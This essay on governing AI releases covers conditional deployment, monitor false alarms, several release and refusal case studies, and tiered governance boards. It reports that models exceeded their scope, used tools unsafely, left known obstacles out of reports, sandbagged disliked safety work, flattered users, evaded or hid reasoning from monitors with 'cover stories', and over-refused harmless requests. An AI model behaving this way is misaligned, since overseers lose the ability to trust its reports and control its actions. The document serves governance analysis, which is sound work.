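Conditions also stop people who are doing nothing wrong. OpenAI warned before the launch that its safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the safeguards on biology requests. Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but they also refused about 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

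False alarms make up a larger share of a monitor's alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. OpenAI simulated Astra's work on 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, and its monitor flagged 34 for serious misbehaviour, about 63 per 100,000. Suppose that was the true rate, and that a monitor catches 90% of such tasks but wrongly stops 0.5% of the others. Out of 100,000 tasks, it would stop about 57 with serious misbehaviour and 500 without, so about nine in ten of the tasks it stopped would be legitimate.

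Interrupting some legitimate tasks may be justified if a harmful task can destroy a company's data and a legitimate one can resume after a minute's review. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task that the monitor stops through the API cannot resume. OpenAI plans to keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This is sensible, but complaints will tend to favor a looser monitor, because people complain when their work is stopped and not when a harm is prevented. An approver should therefore treat any loosening of the monitor as a change to the release that requires a new sign-off.

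### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic uses the same kinds of condition but sells the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November 2026. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

This split goes back to Mythos Preview, which had "strictly limited distribution" from early April, according to deeplearning.ai's *Behold Mythos!* Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for wider access (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). On 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared a base model, but Anthropic removed some of the restrictions in Mythos for a small group of partners (The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and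 Mythos 5 with major gains*). Anthropic kept the arrangement for version 5.1 in September (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)).

According to the legost.in blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 could pass requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them, and was supposed to tell the user. A student with a harmless question about toxins would still get an answer, though from a weaker model. The post also describes a new rule that Anthropic would keep business customers' traffic for 30 days for safety purposes. Keeping this data makes misuse easier to investigate but reduces privacy. OpenAI kept its promise to some customers not to retain their data, so it cannot always explain why its monitor stopped a task.

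Two levels of access protect well against misuse if the vetting works and partners secure their accounts, but they protect poorly against misalignment. If the shared model tends to exceed its authority, both versions may do so, however good a partner's intentions are. Mythos users may be more exposed, since they give the model harder security tasks with fewer restrictions.

### Proportionate release or a way never to refuse

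Supporters of conditions argue that a plain yes or no ignores information about where the danger lies. The danger in Astra's cyber skills lies in particular functions and users, so OpenAI can restrict those and let everyone else write code and essays. Withholding the whole model would also deny defenders a tool that finds flaws before attackers do. Supporters consider the roughly two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 a success, because Anthropic held the model back until it had safeguards that made a wider release reasonable.

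Critics can read the same history as a company finding a way to sell a product it had recently thought too dangerous. A standard written in April that specified what the safeguards had to achieve would help settle which reading is right. Transformer called the Astra launch irresponsible because OpenAI knew that the main evidence for the model's alignment was questionable. It quotes the OpenAI safety researchers Tomek Korbak, who was "deeply worried" about the decline in monitorability, and Marcus Williams, who feared that Astra was already underperforming on safety work it disliked.

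The critics have a point that conditions accumulate. A team that wants to launch can answer almost any finding with another filter, monitor or promise, and each addition makes refusal look less reasonable. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend only more safeguards or more evidence, not a refusal. But conditions do not always lead to a release. CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) that, three weeks after the Astra launch, OpenAI decided not to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

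Astra's conditions against cyber misuse look proportionate, because they remove specific functions from most users and tests show a large effect. Its conditions against misalignment are much less convincing. They depend on alignment tests before release and a monitor afterwards, and a model that can hide its reasoning could get past both. If each would miss one dangerous model in ten for unrelated reasons, together they would miss one in a hundred, but if they tend to miss the same models, they could miss as many as one in ten.

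An approver can guard against this by asking, for every serious finding, which condition addresses it and what test result would show that the condition had failed. If a finding has no such condition, a named person has to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership in effect did this when it released a model it knew was harder to monitor. If nobody with the authority to accept the risk will do so, the system should not be released.

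## Whether the people who sign off will refuse

An executive with the authority to refuse a release may never use it, because the launch date is close, the team has worked on the system for months, and the harm is only a possibility. Five decisions made between 2022 and 2026 show what happened when someone could have refused.

| Case | Finding | Who decided | Outcome | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
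| Early GPT-4 in Bing, India, 2022 | None, because the joint safety board had not reviewed the test | Microsoft | The test went ahead | The board approved it afterwards |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check, 2023 | New bias in a live pilot and no clear gain over caseworkers | The alderman responsible for welfare | Dropped | The city went back to caseworkers |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good scores, but testers felt something was off | OpenAI | Full release | OpenAI withdrew it within days and changed its rules |
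| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse than its predecessor at staying within scope and reporting its work | OpenAI | Cancelled | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No specific incident | Anthropic | Start of training moved to January | Anthropic will extend the delay if safety work falls short |

### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's post of 2 May, the update had looked good in automated tests and in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to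 tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI launched the update because users seemed to like it, a decision it later described as the wrong call. By Sunday 27 April it was rewriting the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

The A/B test could hardly have caught this fault, because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the training and the test both favored responses that users liked. The testers' impression was the best independent evidence the company had.

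An impression is still weak evidence. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault of behaviour, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has about a 17% chance of being faulty, so a company that cancelled every such update would be wrong about five times in six. Holding the update for a week to find out what was bothering the testers would have been a much smaller loss than cancelling it. The good A/B result was no reason to skip that week, since a sycophantic update would have passed too.

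OpenAI responded by making behaviour a formal part of its launch review. It promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to offer some updates to volunteers first. A tester who feels uneasy now has a recognised ground for objecting, although the company still decides how much weight to give the objection.

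### GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI did block a launch over behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was built to do harder tasks with less human help. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users.

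*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Jain told the Journal the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name. Other reports said that the model sometimes went beyond its task without asking and tried to use external tools in unsafe ways. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) also says the model failed to check back with the user for directions.

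These two faults make each other worse. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 1% of tasks and admits it in 90% of those cases. Its users then miss one overreach in every 1,000 tasks. If the agent starts to overreach in 2% of tasks and admits it only 70% of the time, users miss six in every 1,000, even though neither change looks dramatic in a table of test results.

The refusal had commercial downsides for OpenAI. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that it came just before the company's annual developer conference and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. But customers already had GPT-6 Astra, released less than four weeks earlier, and OpenAI planned to keep using the cancelled model's base for later versions of GPT-6. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its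 frontier model for users' hardest projects. For customers, the cancellation was in effect a delay of roughly two to seven weeks, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would give up a model that had taken a year to build and had no replacement coming.

The next release also makes it harder to tell what OpenAI's standard for release is. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the safety overview that OpenAI published with the new models. The models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's system card has a separate section on "blocker deception", which is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning.

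The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2 than in the cancelled model, which would justify the different outcomes. Outsiders cannot easily check, because OpenAI publishes detailed results for models it releases and said very little about the cancelled one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra, a different model with the same version number as the cancelled one. A published limit, such as a maximum share of reports that omit a known obstacle, would show whether OpenAI applied the same standard in both months.

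Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford says in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the cause of the failure in place, so a developer needs evidence that the improvement holds on other tests. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compares releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but says the published information does not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Both support the refusal. Barez and Jackson want outsiders to have a say in the next release decision, and the change between September and November is a fairly good argument for that.

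### Microsoft's test in India

The people who sign off can refuse a release only if someone asks for their approval first. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, and each company was supposed to get its approval before deploying the most capable models. In late 2022, Microsoft mixed results from an early version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine for some users in India without waiting for the board's approval.

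The public learned of this in June 2024, when the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described it to the New York Times. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It then confirmed that they had used an early version of what became GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand, but said the board had approved them later. According to Kokotajlo, the board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

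OpenAI's directors had learned of the breach earlier, but only by accident. The journalist Keach Hagey reports that an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in a hallway and asked about it after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Sam Altman told directors the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but when the director Helen Toner asked for the paperwork, it showed approval for only one. Episodes like these contributed to the directors' decision to remove Altman in November 2023. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left.

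The joint board had formal authority to refuse, but Microsoft had the model and could run it anyway. An approval requirement is stronger if software enforces it. At the telephone company, for example, the agent could need a digital key to reach real customers, and the system could issue that key only when it finds a signed approval for that exact version and share of customers. An engineer in a hurry could still bypass this, but would have to do so deliberately and would leave a record. Refusing is harder at the later approval, once a test is running and nothing terrible has happened, because the board then has to tell a partner to switch off something that seems to work rather than tell it to wait.

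### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's decision about its welfare model is the clearest refusal of the five. The city built Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved closer investigation, and hoped it would be fairer than its caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a detailed investigation of the project in June 2025. The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. Developers reweighted the training data, the gap nearly closed, and the city began a pilot with real applications in 2023.

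The model was biased again in the pilot, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also not clearly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of welfare, ended the project that November.

Refusing Smart Check was easier than refusing a frontier model for several reasons. The city had no competitor about to launch a similar model, and it had spent hundreds of thousands of euros on the project, not billions. It could also keep using the existing process, which the pilot had compared with the model. An advisory council that included welfare recipients had opposed the model from early on, so approving it would also have been politically damaging. Nobody's bonus depended on the launch, and Groot Wassink answered to voters for any harm.

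Dropping the model did not make the welfare checks fair, because caseworkers can be biased too. The city had started the project partly in the hope of improving on their decisions. An approver who refuses a system because it is flawed should compare it with what people will use instead. Here the comparison supported the refusal, because the pilot showed no clear gain to offset the new bias.

### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

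On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, so Anthropic was not holding back a finished model, though the release will probably be later as a result. Some headlines called it a release delay, including that of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, but the article itself reports that Anthropic pushed back training.

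Anthropic delayed training its latest model to strengthen security and alignment, and it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had caused the delay. In recent months the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and it was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026).

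Anthropic therefore slowed down without a finding that forced it to, which is encouraging, but it is less clear what would make it wait longer. "Not satisfied" is the same kind of condition as "human oversight of contract sales" in the telephone company's first draft. If Anthropic had said in November which attacks its security had to withstand by January, outsiders could later judge whether it had kept its word.

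Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would give up almost half its lead over a rival three months behind. Investors did not seem to mind, and the shares closed 15.9% higher that day, but this is poor evidence because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption were also circulating. In September, Jackson had seen signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

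Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model for research aimed at improving future models. This is a small release gate inside the company, and much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for legislation. During the wait, research continues with the older model, so the cost depends on how much better the new one is. If a new model makes research faster by a fraction $g$, a wait of $w$ days sets the work back by

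$$\frac{w\,g}{1+g}\ \text{days}.$$

If a model speeds research up by 20%, a 14-day wait sets research back about 2.3 days and a 90-day wait sets it back 15. If the model doubles the speed, the delays are 7 and 45 days. A fixed wait therefore sets research back more for larger improvements, which are also the ones that most need checking. A 14-day wait would be long enough for Apollo Research's three days of tests on GPT-6 Astra, but too short for the three weeks that METR spent attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems in March.

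### How rivals enter the decision

An approver at a frontier developer has to consider what happens if the company refuses and a competitor does not. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written this consideration into their policies.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system that has dangerous capabilities but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

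The last condition would keep companies from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards, but one careless company could still pull the others down close to its own level. Suppose OpenAI requires filters that stop 95% of attempts at misuse, and a competitor releases an equally capable model with filters that stop 40%. OpenAI could then argue for 50%. The competitor could not use the same clause to go below 40%, because its filters would already be the weaker ones.

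The condition about overall risk depends on marginal risk, the amount that one more release adds to the existing danger. Suppose the annual chance of some catastrophe is 1% with no unguarded model on the market, 3% with one and 3.2% with two. A company that assumes its competitor will release a model calculates that its own release adds only 0.2 percentage points. If two companies both reason this way before either has released anything, both approve their releases and together add 2.2 points. This reasoning is sound when the competitor has already released an equivalent model that nobody can recall, but much weaker when the competitor's release is only a forecast.

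Anthropic's policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report if marginal risk is central to the case. The extra check is sensible because almost any developer could use the excuse that others are doing it anyway. But someone has to decide whether the argument is central, and executives who wanted to avoid a vote could write a report that relied mainly on safeguards and mentioned competitors only in support. A stricter rule would require approval whenever deleting the paragraphs about competitors would change the conclusion.

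Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on how it compares with its rivals. When version 3.0 of the policy appeared in February 2026, TIME reported that Anthropic promised to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders both believed the company was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The second promise is easy to escape in a close race, because developers within a few months of each other can each honestly doubt that they lead, so none has to wait. Amodei presented the November delay as voluntary, not as required by this promise.

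Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also favour safety. Anthropic's recruits tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may well happen with practices that recruits and customers can see, such as a published Risk Report or an announced delay, but it cannot happen with a refusal that nobody outside the company hears about. The effect also has to compete with the more direct incentive Jackson describes, that a rival can use the delay to take customers.

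### Withheld from the public but used inside

"Do not deploy" usually means that the public does not get the model, though employees may still use it. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources who describe a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to stop releasing future frontier models publicly and reserve them for internal use. Some sources would go further and stop training new models. According to the sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell and have struggled to make them safe enough to release.

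The sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article cannot show how common these views are among staff. It does show that a company can get a lot of use out of a model without releasing it to the public. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems.

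A company can more easily refuse a public release if it can still use the model internally, because it keeps some of the benefit. But limiting a misaligned model to internal use gives little protection. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in, and the Axios sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A model that gives false accounts of its work may do more damage inside the company than outside if researchers are using it to build and test its successor.

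An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said that the company's responsibility begins in training. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Jain similarly said that the company wants development to be safe internally and when it ships a model to users. Neither statement specifies who may use a withheld model, or for what.

People who refuse a release should therefore state what happens to the system next. The telephone company could refuse to give its agent to customers but let call-centre staff use it to look up bills. That may be reasonable, but it is a constrained deployment and needs its own sign-off and conditions. For GPT-6.1 Astra, a complete decision would have listed the research teams that could keep using the model, the tools it could access, and the date by which OpenAI would either fix it or shut it down.

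If companies stopped releasing their strongest models, the public would also have the least information for judging the most dangerous ones. California's law requires a summary of the risk assessment when a developer releases a new model, and Transluce may not publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models. Mills reports a compromise in which companies would keep the models internal but offer products built on them for particular fields, such as science or mathematics. This would restrict misuse, but somebody would still have to decide whether the underlying models were safe to run.

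### Decisions that leave no trace

Approvers refused in about half of the five cases, but this is very weak evidence of how often they refuse in general, because none of the cases came to light through a routine report of what a company had approved and refused. Users noticed what was wrong with GPT-4o. A newspaper reported the end of GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI confirmed it, and a former employee revealed the test in India about a year and a half later. Amsterdam opened its project to journalists. Anthropic announced its own delay in an essay arguing for new laws.

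Suppose two companies each decide whether to release 100 AI systems, each with a serious audit finding. The first company refuses to release 40 and announces two of those refusals. It releases the other 60, and three go visibly wrong. The second refuses to release four, announces two of those refusals, and releases 96, of which three go visibly wrong. The public sees two refusals and three failures from each company, although the first refuses ten times as often.

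A release that goes well is also weak evidence that approving it was right. If each release has a 4% chance of a serious failure, an executive who approves everything has an even chance of getting through 17 releases without one. Yet in the telephone company's calculation, constrained release was the better choice at 4%, so all 17 approvals would have been wrong. It is also hard to tell whether a refusal was right, because nobody sees what the release would have done. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have been harmless, OpenAI gave up the release for no benefit, but no one will ever be able to show that.

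Better records would partly help. A company could log every request for sign-off with the findings, objections, decision and reasons, and let an outside auditor publish the totals without naming unreleased products. The most informative figures would probably be how often the approver overruled an objection from testers or risk staff, and how those releases turned out compared with the rest. Even a complete log would leave out systems that teams abandoned or repaired because they expected a refusal, and a strict approver may have the most effect on those systems.

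## How a governance board applies the three outcomes across many systems

Suppose the telephone company now has 120 AI systems, from a tool that drafts meeting notes to one that disconnects customers who have not paid. If each department head decides alone, one may release a system despite the same audit finding that led another to block a release, and nobody will notice because nobody sees both decisions. So the company sets up a governance board, a committee of senior managers and specialists that answers to the directors.

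The governance board doesn't have time to make every decision, so it has to delegate most of them and keep the ones that could do the most harm. If each of the company's 120 systems needs a yearly review and also changes twice a year in ways that call for a new decision, the company has 360 decisions to make each year. A board that meets for three hours a month would have six minutes for each.

### Inventory and risk tiers

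To apply the three outcomes across many systems, the company needs an inventory of every system with its owner, version, purpose, users, data, suppliers and current release outcome. The inventory should include systems still in development, so that the company can find reviewers well before launch. The easiest systems to miss are probably those that nobody bought as AI, such as a chatbot that a supplier added to software the company already had.

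The company then sorts the systems into tiers:

| Tier | Example | Who signs off | Approval expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Drafts meeting notes for staff | The team's manager, using a checklist | 24 months |
| Medium | Answers customers' questions about network coverage | The department head, once risk staff agree | 12 months |
| High | Reads out billing records, or disconnects customers | The governance board | 6 months |

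Under this scheme, the head of operations could no longer approve the customer-service agent alone.

Examiner guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, suggests a sensible basis for tiers. Banks may classify a system by its potential consequences, its autonomy and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that helps staff write drafts.

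A team in a hurry has a reason to describe its system as low-tier, so someone outside the team has to check the classification. Suppose a company has classified 80 systems as low-tier, but eight of them belong in a higher tier. If risk staff re-examine 20 of the 80 at random, they have a 91% chance of finding at least one of the eight. If only two are in the wrong tier, the chance is 44%, so finding no errors in the sample is weak evidence that every system is in the right tier.

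Sorting systems into tiers can also obscure a risk that many of them share. Suppose 40 of the low-tier systems depend on the same supplier's language model, and each has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given quarter. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more systems fail together is practically zero. If the failures all come from a fault in the shared model, there is a 1% chance that all 40 systems fail at once. The expected number of failures is 0.4 in both cases. The company should put the shared model itself in the high tier, even if each system that uses it poses little risk on its own.

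### What banks and hospitals do

Banks have sorted models by risk for longer than most organisations have. From 2011, large US banks followed SR 11-7, guidance on losses from faulty or misused models. In April 2026, bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, which a bank might measure by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. For an immaterial model, the bank may do little more than list it and watch for signs that it is becoming material. A material model needs much closer oversight, and the bank generally validates it before first use by assessing how well it works and where its limits are. If an urgent business need requires using the model before validation, the bank should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations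 and decide on suitable controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. The bank is then deploying with constraints, and the finding behind them is the missing validation.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Standing is easy to overlook, but a validator may be right about a model and still have no effect if the head of lending can ignore the report.

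SR 26-2 is less demanding than its predecessor, SR 11-7, which called for a review of every model at least once a year. The new guidance lets the frequency vary. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

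It also leaves out generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover a mortgage chatbot built on a language model. The OCC's examiner guidance, published later in the year, fills some of this gap. It covers 16 areas of control for what it calls "super intelligence", following an executive order of October 2026, but its risk tiers are only illustrative. State supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, got their own questions, documents and risk tiers in September (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). US banks therefore have plenty of advice on how to review a chatbot, but must still decide for themselves when to refuse one.

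Other organisations could copy the silent testing stage that Duke University's health system uses to review algorithms for patient care. A committee there has overseen these algorithms since 2021, and in 2022 its members reported that it was managing 52 models. In silent testing, a new model first makes predictions about current patients, but clinicians do not see the predictions. The committee can compare them with what happened to the patients before it allows a limited trial and then general use. Silent testing exposes nobody to the model's mistakes, though it can't show how clinicians will respond to its advice.

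### Central boards and delegated sign-off

Microsoft is one of the few companies to publish figures on its caseload. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses" between July 2025 and June 2026, and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features. That is about nine sensitive-use reviews and 48 product reviews a week. Over 30% of the sensitive-use cases involved AI agents, and about 30% came from staff who build custom systems for customers.

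Microsoft has traditionally counted a use as sensitive if it could affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, injure them physically or psychologically, or threaten human rights. Its Office of Responsible AI also defines "restricted uses", which have specific limits on development or deployment, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. With a standing restriction, a governance board doesn't have to debate the same case repeatedly.

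These totals count reviews, not outcomes, so they can't show how often reviewers refused. In 2023, Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported that Microsoft said it had declined to build and deploy some AI applications, which shows that refusal was possible but not how common it was.

The main reason to decide centrally is consistency. A governance board may see a hundred AI releases a year, while a department head may see three. Board members can compare a case with earlier ones and notice that four teams have reported the same faulty component. They also have no launch target to meet, and the department head does not have to deliver an unpopular refusal alone.

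There are also good reasons to delegate decisions to departments. The network department knows that cutting off a line can silence a medical alarm, but the governance board would know this only if someone had put it in the summary. A department head who will run the system also has to deal with its failures, while members of a ten-person committee may each feel only slightly responsible for them. Central review can also create a backlog. If the board can decide nine cases a month and ten arrive, twelve will be waiting after a year. Teams will avoid the wait by splitting a project into pieces that each look low-tier.

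The Federal Reserve favors no particular structure because it considers the rigor of the review to be what determines the quality of validation. Still, delegation works best where mistakes are frequent, visible and easy to undo, because the approver can learn from them. A department head will never gain that kind of experience with bulk data theft, so the governance board should write the criteria for everyone and decide the high-tier cases itself. Risk staff should review a sample of the other decisions.

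A governance board can also give the authority to refuse systems to more people than the authority to approve them. A team whose system is wrongly refused will complain, and the board can correct the mistake, but when a manager wrongly approves a system, there may be nothing to complain about until it does harm.

### What sends a decision upwards

A tier reflects what people expected of a system before testing. Escalation triggers deal with what they learn afterwards. The telephone company might use these:

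| Trigger | Example | Who decides | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A finding has an impact score of 4 or 5, however unlikely the harm | Governance board | Before release, or within two working days if the system is live |
| Affected group | The harm would fall on children or on customers who have asked for extra protection | Governance board, after hearing from someone who speaks for them | Next monthly meeting |
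| Irreversibility | The system can delete records or cut off a line | Governance board, or the chief executive if nothing can undo the harm | Before release |
| Legal exposure | The release may break a law or a contract | The company's chief lawyer can hold it, and the governance board decides | Five working days |
| Missing evidence | A required test returned no result | The head of risk can allow limited use for up to 30 days; anything more goes to the governance board | Before release |
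| Reviewers disagree | Two reviewers' ratings would lead to different outcomes | Chair of the governance board, who reads both opinions | Five working days |
| Change after approval | The system gets a new model, data source or group of users | The original approver, though risk staff can insist on a full review | Before the change goes live |

The severity trigger uses the impact score alone because a combined score would rank a leaked address with many trivial faults.

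Each deadline also needs a default. An unreleased system should stay unreleased by default. Choosing a default for a live system is harder, because stopping a system such as a fraud filter can do more damage than its fault does. The company should therefore choose each live system's fallback when it approves the system.

Too many triggers can easily defeat the purpose of delegation. If each of the seven triggers applied to 10% of systems, independently of the others, 52% of systems would go to somebody higher up. At 5% each, 30% would. A company that finds that most of its low-tier systems reach the governance board should narrow the triggers or acknowledge that its tiers are wrong.

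In August 2026 OpenAI adopted a much shorter deadline for its own research. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as immediate.

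If each step takes the full half-hour, the activity could continue for an hour after the system first flags it, which is a long time if an agent is breaking into something. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all use of Astra with tools, and for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools in models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule governs running systems, so it does not decide whether a product may launch.

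The default is the part most worth copying, because staff do not have to prove that something is wrong before they pause. Suppose that letting a real attack continue would do 200 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. Pausing is then the better choice whenever the chance of a real attack is above 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. Few people could prove anything at that level of suspicion, so requiring proof would lead to far too few pauses. However, tired staff may get into the habit of dismissing alerts in the 29th minute, so a company using such a rule should have someone else re-examine a sample of the dismissed alerts.

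### One finding, three outcomes

Suppose three of the telephone company's systems use the same component to look up customers. Testers find that it retrieves the wrong person's record in three of every 1,000 lookups, usually because two customers share a name. All three systems get the same finding.

| System | Lookups a month | Wrong records a month | What a wrong record does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
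| Counts complaints by region for a monthly report | 10,000 | 30 | Puts a complaint in the wrong region | Deploy |
| Shows call-centre staff a summary of the caller's account | 50,000 | 150 | Shows staff another customer's details | Deploy with constraints |
| Disconnects customers who have not paid | 2,000 | 6 | Cuts off someone who has paid | Do not deploy |

The complaints report can go ahead because 30 misplaced complaints in 10,000 will hardly change the regional totals. For the call-centre tool, the governance board hides addresses and payment details from the summary and requires staff to check the caller's date of birth against the record. Two customers with the same name rarely share a date of birth, so staff should catch nearly all of the 150. The approval lasts three months, and the tool is switched off if an audit of calls finds that staff are skipping the check.

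The disconnection system makes the fewest mistakes of the three, but nobody is there to catch them. One of the six customers might need to call an ambulance that night. The governance board could release a version that only proposes disconnections for a person to confirm. If the department says it has no staff for this, the board should refuse to release the system.

The decisions are consistent because the governance board asked each time who gets hurt, whether anyone can step in before the harm happens and whether the company can undo it. Ranking the systems by number of errors would have made the board strictest with the call-centre tool, and applying one rule to the finding in every system would have either blocked a harmless report or allowed the disconnections. The board should also link the three records, so that a repair to the shared component leads to a new review of all three systems.

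Two findings with the same severity can also need different actions. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) presents a method that builds on the results of an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. For each weakness, the method adds where it lies in the system, how mature the practice is, how mature it should be given the risk, and what to do about it. The paper applies the method to an accident in October 2023, when another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car stopped, then began pulling over, as it was programmed to do, with the pedestrian still underneath.

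Two of the resulting records have the method's worst grade, "major nonconformity". One concerns how Cruise communicated and disclosed what had happened, and the other concerns the car's behaviour after the collision, when it pulled over. For governance weaknesses like the first, the recommended actions include controls on disclosure, clearer accountability and monitoring for omissions. For the car's behaviour, they include validating the control logic and making the car stay still or fail safely. Neither set of actions would fix the other problem. The driving fault is a reason to keep the cars off the road until engineers fix it, and the disclosure fault gives a regulator reason to doubt the company when it says they have fixed it.

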